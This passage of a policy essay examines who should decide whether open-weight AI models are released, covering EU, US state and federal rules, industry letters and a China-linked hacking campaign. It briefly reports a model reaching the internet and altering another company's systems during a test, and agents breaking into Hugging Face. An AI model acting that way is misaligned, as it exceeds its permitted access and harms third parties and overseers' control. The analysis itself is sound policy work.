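The campaign fits Concordia AI's finding that V4 Pro could help a hacker but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Vapor Panda likewise had a person directing the work, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, and a Google researcher said there was still no evidence of hacking without human direction. The comparison is only approximate because the attackers may have used a different DeepSeek model.

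It is less clear that publishing the weights made the campaign possible. The press accounts don't establish whether the group ran its own copy of the model or paid for a hosted service. If it used DeepSeek's service, the company could have noticed the attacks and closed the accounts, and its monitoring would be at fault. The group also used a second commercial model, and the documentation for ARTEX suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The marginal risk of DeepSeek's open release was therefore smaller than one might infer from the number of victims, though refusals and monitoring by those American companies might have slowed the group.

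If the group did run its own copy, DeepSeek couldn't see the attacks. Information about misuse then has to come from security companies, which see the victims' networks but can't always tell which model the attacker used.

ARTEX itself is still circulating, including in a commercial edition, although its developer took the code down in October because people were misusing it.

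## What do laws require, and who else could decide?

No law in the European Union or the United States requires developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. EU law lets the European Commission act against a dangerous model, though usually after its release, and American state laws mostly require companies to publish documents about their own procedures. These laws still affect the internal decision because they determine what staff must write down, whom the company must involve and what it risks by breaking its own rules. In China, the government could stop a release even if the company had approved it.

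### Europe's exemption for open models

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, but these have little to do with whether the model is safe to publish.

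The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin pointed out when Meta had not yet decided whether to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. The Act presumes systemic risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Above that level, developers of open and closed models have the same duties. They must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

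A developer can also lose the exemption by using a restrictive licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence isn't open source if it forbids commercial use or makes the largest users ask for separate permission. Llama's licence would fail that test, and Mistral's licence for Large 4, which restricts hosting companies, probably would too.

These duties mostly don't apply to people who retrain a published model. The guidelines treat them as developers of a new model only if they use more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. In practice, only the company that publishes the weights has a legal duty to anticipate tampering.

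### What the Code of Practice asks of the people who decide

The details are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finished in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act.

Signatories to the Code must define levels of risk that they can measure, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, and explain how they use those levels to judge whether a risk is acceptable. They add a safety margin in case their tests missed something or somebody removes the safeguards. They may release the model only if they find the risk acceptable. The Code doesn't define "acceptable", so the company still makes that judgement.

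Open releases have to meet a harder standard in practice. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company plans to distribute the model, and testers must try to draw out the model's abilities as well as a real attacker could. That comes close to requiring adversarial fine-tuning. If a risk becomes unacceptable later, signatories are supposed to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, which they can't do with weights people have downloaded.

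The Code also requires companies to define who is responsible for what. A company meets this duty if it divides responsibility among four roles, in an arrangement that resembles the three lines of defence. Executives who run research or products own the risks they create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not run research or product development. A board committee oversees the process, and someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that it works. Meta's April 2026 rules don't fit this arrangement well, because the chief AI officer both leads model development and approves releases.

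Signatories must get qualified outside evaluators to test the model, unless they searched early and found none, or the model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. The evaluators can't depend on the company financially or operationally. They and the company's own testers should get enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked its reviewers to propose only changes that it could make within 14.

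The comparison with an earlier model is stricter than the usual marginal-risk argument. A signatory can use another model as a safe reference only if that model went through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code was published. The signatory must also know in detail how that model was built and what safeguards it has. A developer therefore can't avoid outside evaluation just because a rival has published an equally capable model, though having the rival's weights does help the developer learn about that model.

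Before release, a signatory must also prepare a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. For releases that require this report, the AI Office may therefore have much of the information about OpenAI or Mistral that outsiders can't get. The public gets at most a summary of the risks and safeguards, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

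### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

The list of the Code's signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Mistral, but no leading Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

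The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

These powers suit hosted models better than published weights. A signatory doesn't have to deliver its report until the day it puts the model on the market. It can send the full version up to 15 business days late if it has submitted an interim one and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Officials could therefore receive the full report on an open model three weeks after people began downloading it. An order to withdraw the model would remove only the official copy in Europe. The threat of a large fine may make a company more careful before a release, but the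 Commission doesn't approve releases in advance.

### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and consider the results when deciding whether to deploy a model. Before or when they deploy it, they must publish a report that summarises the assessment and the extent of outsiders' involvement. Letting others copy or modify a model counts as deployment, so publishing its weights does too.

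A large developer that breaks its own framework violates California law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives some legal force to rules that companies used to be free to ignore. If Meta's April commitment to adversarial fine-tuning still applied to Muse Spark Open, and the model was large enough to be covered, Meta would have risked a penalty by skipping that step. Meta hasn't said whether it skipped it. A million dollars is small next to what Meta spends on AI, and a company can avoid violations by writing a vaguer framework.

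New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with size limits and duties similar to California's. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes both states as requiring a published safety framework and a system card. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped that ban and brought the law close to California's.

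CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an American think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that across the country the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. California's governor vetoed one of the demanding bills, SB 1047, in 2024.

The third law, Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026 and adds outside audits. An outside auditor can find that a company skipped a required test, as an internal auditor might. Anthropic, which supported all three laws, says a government power to block deployments would go beyond anything in current law, so the auditors presumably can't refuse a release.

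| Rule | Whom it covers | What it demands | Can an outside body stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Testing and risk reduction | Not in advance; the Commission can order withdrawal afterwards |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with such models | A finding that the risk is acceptable, outside evaluation, a report to the AI Office | No; the company judges the risk |
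| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | A published framework and a report on each new model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California, from January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models | Outside audits | Apparently not |

### What Washington has done

In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for checking the hacking abilities of new models before release. Companies take part voluntarily, and the administration decided not to publish the text. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the framework exempts open-weight models made by American companies. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* (2026) offered two explanations: users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, which would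 make a safety review fairly ineffective, and the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

The explanation about safeguards is weak, because a reviewer can test a model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the review should cover open models, and gave Meta as an example. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems during a test in an environment that an outside contractor had misconfigured. Meta disclosed this in August, weeks after it began selling access to the model and while it planned to publish the weights of version 1.2.

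In September President Trump and six companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The US government has nevertheless shown that it can cut off access to a model quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. This worked because Anthropic held the weights.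 Officials would have to stop an open model before its weights were published, and no federal rule requires developers to announce their release plans.

### Proposals for moving the decision

Anthropic proposes letting government officials "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe in biology, hacking, loss of human control or automated AI research, with fines tied to global revenue. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A government agency, or private organisations that it authorises and inspects, would test each model, and officials could then block or reverse its release.

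An aviation authority can ground an aircraft that turns out to be faulty, but a regulator couldn't withdraw an open model's weights once they were public. Its only effective option would be to block the release.

Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. This would protect start-ups and universities, but it would also exempt a small company that published a very capable model, even though the harm a published model can do depends on its abilities, not its developer's income.

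Other proposals would require outside evaluation but leave the decision with the developer. NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended in 2024 that the government define which models need testing before anyone publishes their weights. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a more detailed framework. It requires the federal testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate a model before release but doesn't let CAISI block it, and the developer may release the model if CAISI misses a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every release.

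The deadline matters most for open weights because the developer can't recall them after release. Suppose CAISI has 30 days to evaluate a model but needs 40. If it finds a serious flaw in a hosted model on day 40, the developer can switch the model off. If the developer published the weights on day 31, CAISI can only warn people. Even without a veto, an evaluator therefore needs the right to finish before release.

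CAISI would also have to change. According to another article in Tech Policy Press, it works through voluntary agreements and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government, not an independent evaluator. Third Way, an American think tank, wants a mandatory, independent review of whether a model is safe to release.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes offering leading AI companies protection from antitrust law. In return, a company that accepted would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The companies want the protection so that they can work together against security threats, including the theft of their models. Just Security, a law and policy site, explains that company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact counterparts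 at rival firms because antitrust law is unclear.

Under this trade, the company would give up the choice of whether to publish any models, and the evaluators could veto each one. Today an executive can keep a model closed for business reasons, as Meta may have done with Muse Wonder. Under the trade, that executive would want the model to fail its evaluation, while the public and the company's competitors would want it to pass, so the company shouldn't choose the evaluators alone. The institute accepts that few models would be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and harmless to their owners' trade secrets.

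*Position* (2025), a paper on small "analog" models, goes further and proposes requiring leading companies to publish scaled-down versions of their closed models after a delay, so that outside researchers can study them. Here too the law would determine whether to publish, and the company would mainly decide how to make the small version safe.

### Should developers keep the decision?

The best-known defence of open weights is Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. PPC Land counted 77 signatories in late July, and about 270 organisations had signed by August, including Meta, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Mistral. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the companies were reacting to talk in Washington of restrictions after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models.

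The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but argue that open models increase competition, let customers avoid dependence on one supplier, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They add that a few closed models create single points of failure, since people can steal or misuse those too. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

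Some evidence supports the argument that open models help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that it ran on its own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute. But this is one case with one open model, and defenders could get the same help from a hosted model if its provider gave vetted users better access.

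Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined to sign the letter. In a post Anthropic published three days after the letter, Amodei denied ever seeking a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks the tests should determine whether open ones are riskier. He disputes that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that in biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

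Both sides may be right about different fields. A software maker can issue a patch in days, so a model that finds flaws can help defenders if they get it early enough. Nobody can fix weaknesses in human immune systems that fast. The demand for demonstrated harm is therefore hard to defend for biology, because by the time anyone had demonstrated it, the weights could not be recalled.

Anthropic has an obvious interest here because it sells only closed models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. Most of the signatories also have interests, as developers of open models, sellers of the chips and servers that run them, or businesses that want to use open models cheaply.

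People who distrust regulators have better arguments than those in the letter. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that government control over which models people can use could become control over information. The June order against Anthropic gives some support to that fear, since one department's decision cut off every customer overnight. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but that any licensing system should still include free-speech protections. American courts generally expect such protections to include a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. Amodei would limit the government's power to four risks and add measures against political favouritism.

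Regulators may also know too little and move too slowly. Amodei concedes that they often lack the information to make good decisions, and complains in the same essay that a new medicine typically takes seven to eight years to get American or European approval. An AI model that waited even one year would be obsolete, so an AI regulator modelled on those for aviation or medicine would need far more staff and much shorter deadlines than they have.

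The case for letting an outside body decide starts with the developers' conflict of interest, because they gain from a release while other people bear much of the harm. A regulator could apply the same limit to every company in its territory, which would answer the complaint that holding back only helps rivals. It could also set a fixed limit on model capabilities, so that small increases from one release to the next didn't add up unnoticed.

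A public body would also need independence from people who want releases. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build American open-source AI, which makes it an unlikely judge of whether to stop a release. A narrow veto seems easier to defend than a general licence. An agency outside the White House would test only the most capable models, so most open releases would never reach it. It would test models with their refusals trained away, and could refuse publication only because of risks in biology or another field where defenders can't catch up.

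### Releases from other countries

Even a good regulator would govern only the companies in its jurisdiction. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. If the US government blocked an American release while an equally capable Chinese model was already available, attackers would download the Chinese one, and law-abiding American developers would lose the most.

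A refusal is still useful when the American model is ahead. Open models trail the best closed ones at hacking by several months, so blocking the publication of a leading closed model could give defenders about that long to prepare, but it would not protect them permanently.

Governments could try to keep foreign models out, but *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented at all. For example, after Italy's data-protection authority acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the weights stayed on Hugging Face. Amodei opposes barring American businesses from using Chinese models, because a ban on legitimate businesses would probably not stop criminals. He concludes that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible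 because it is in China's interest too.

Rules can also influence companies that never agreed to them. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 covers the same four risks as the EU's Code of Practice, and its definition of loss of control, as the press reported it, is nearly word for word the Code's. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in Europe, and DeepSeek published its policy four months after the Commission gained its powers. DeepSeek hasn't said that it borrowed from the Code, but the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence. DeepSeek's own committee still approves its releases.
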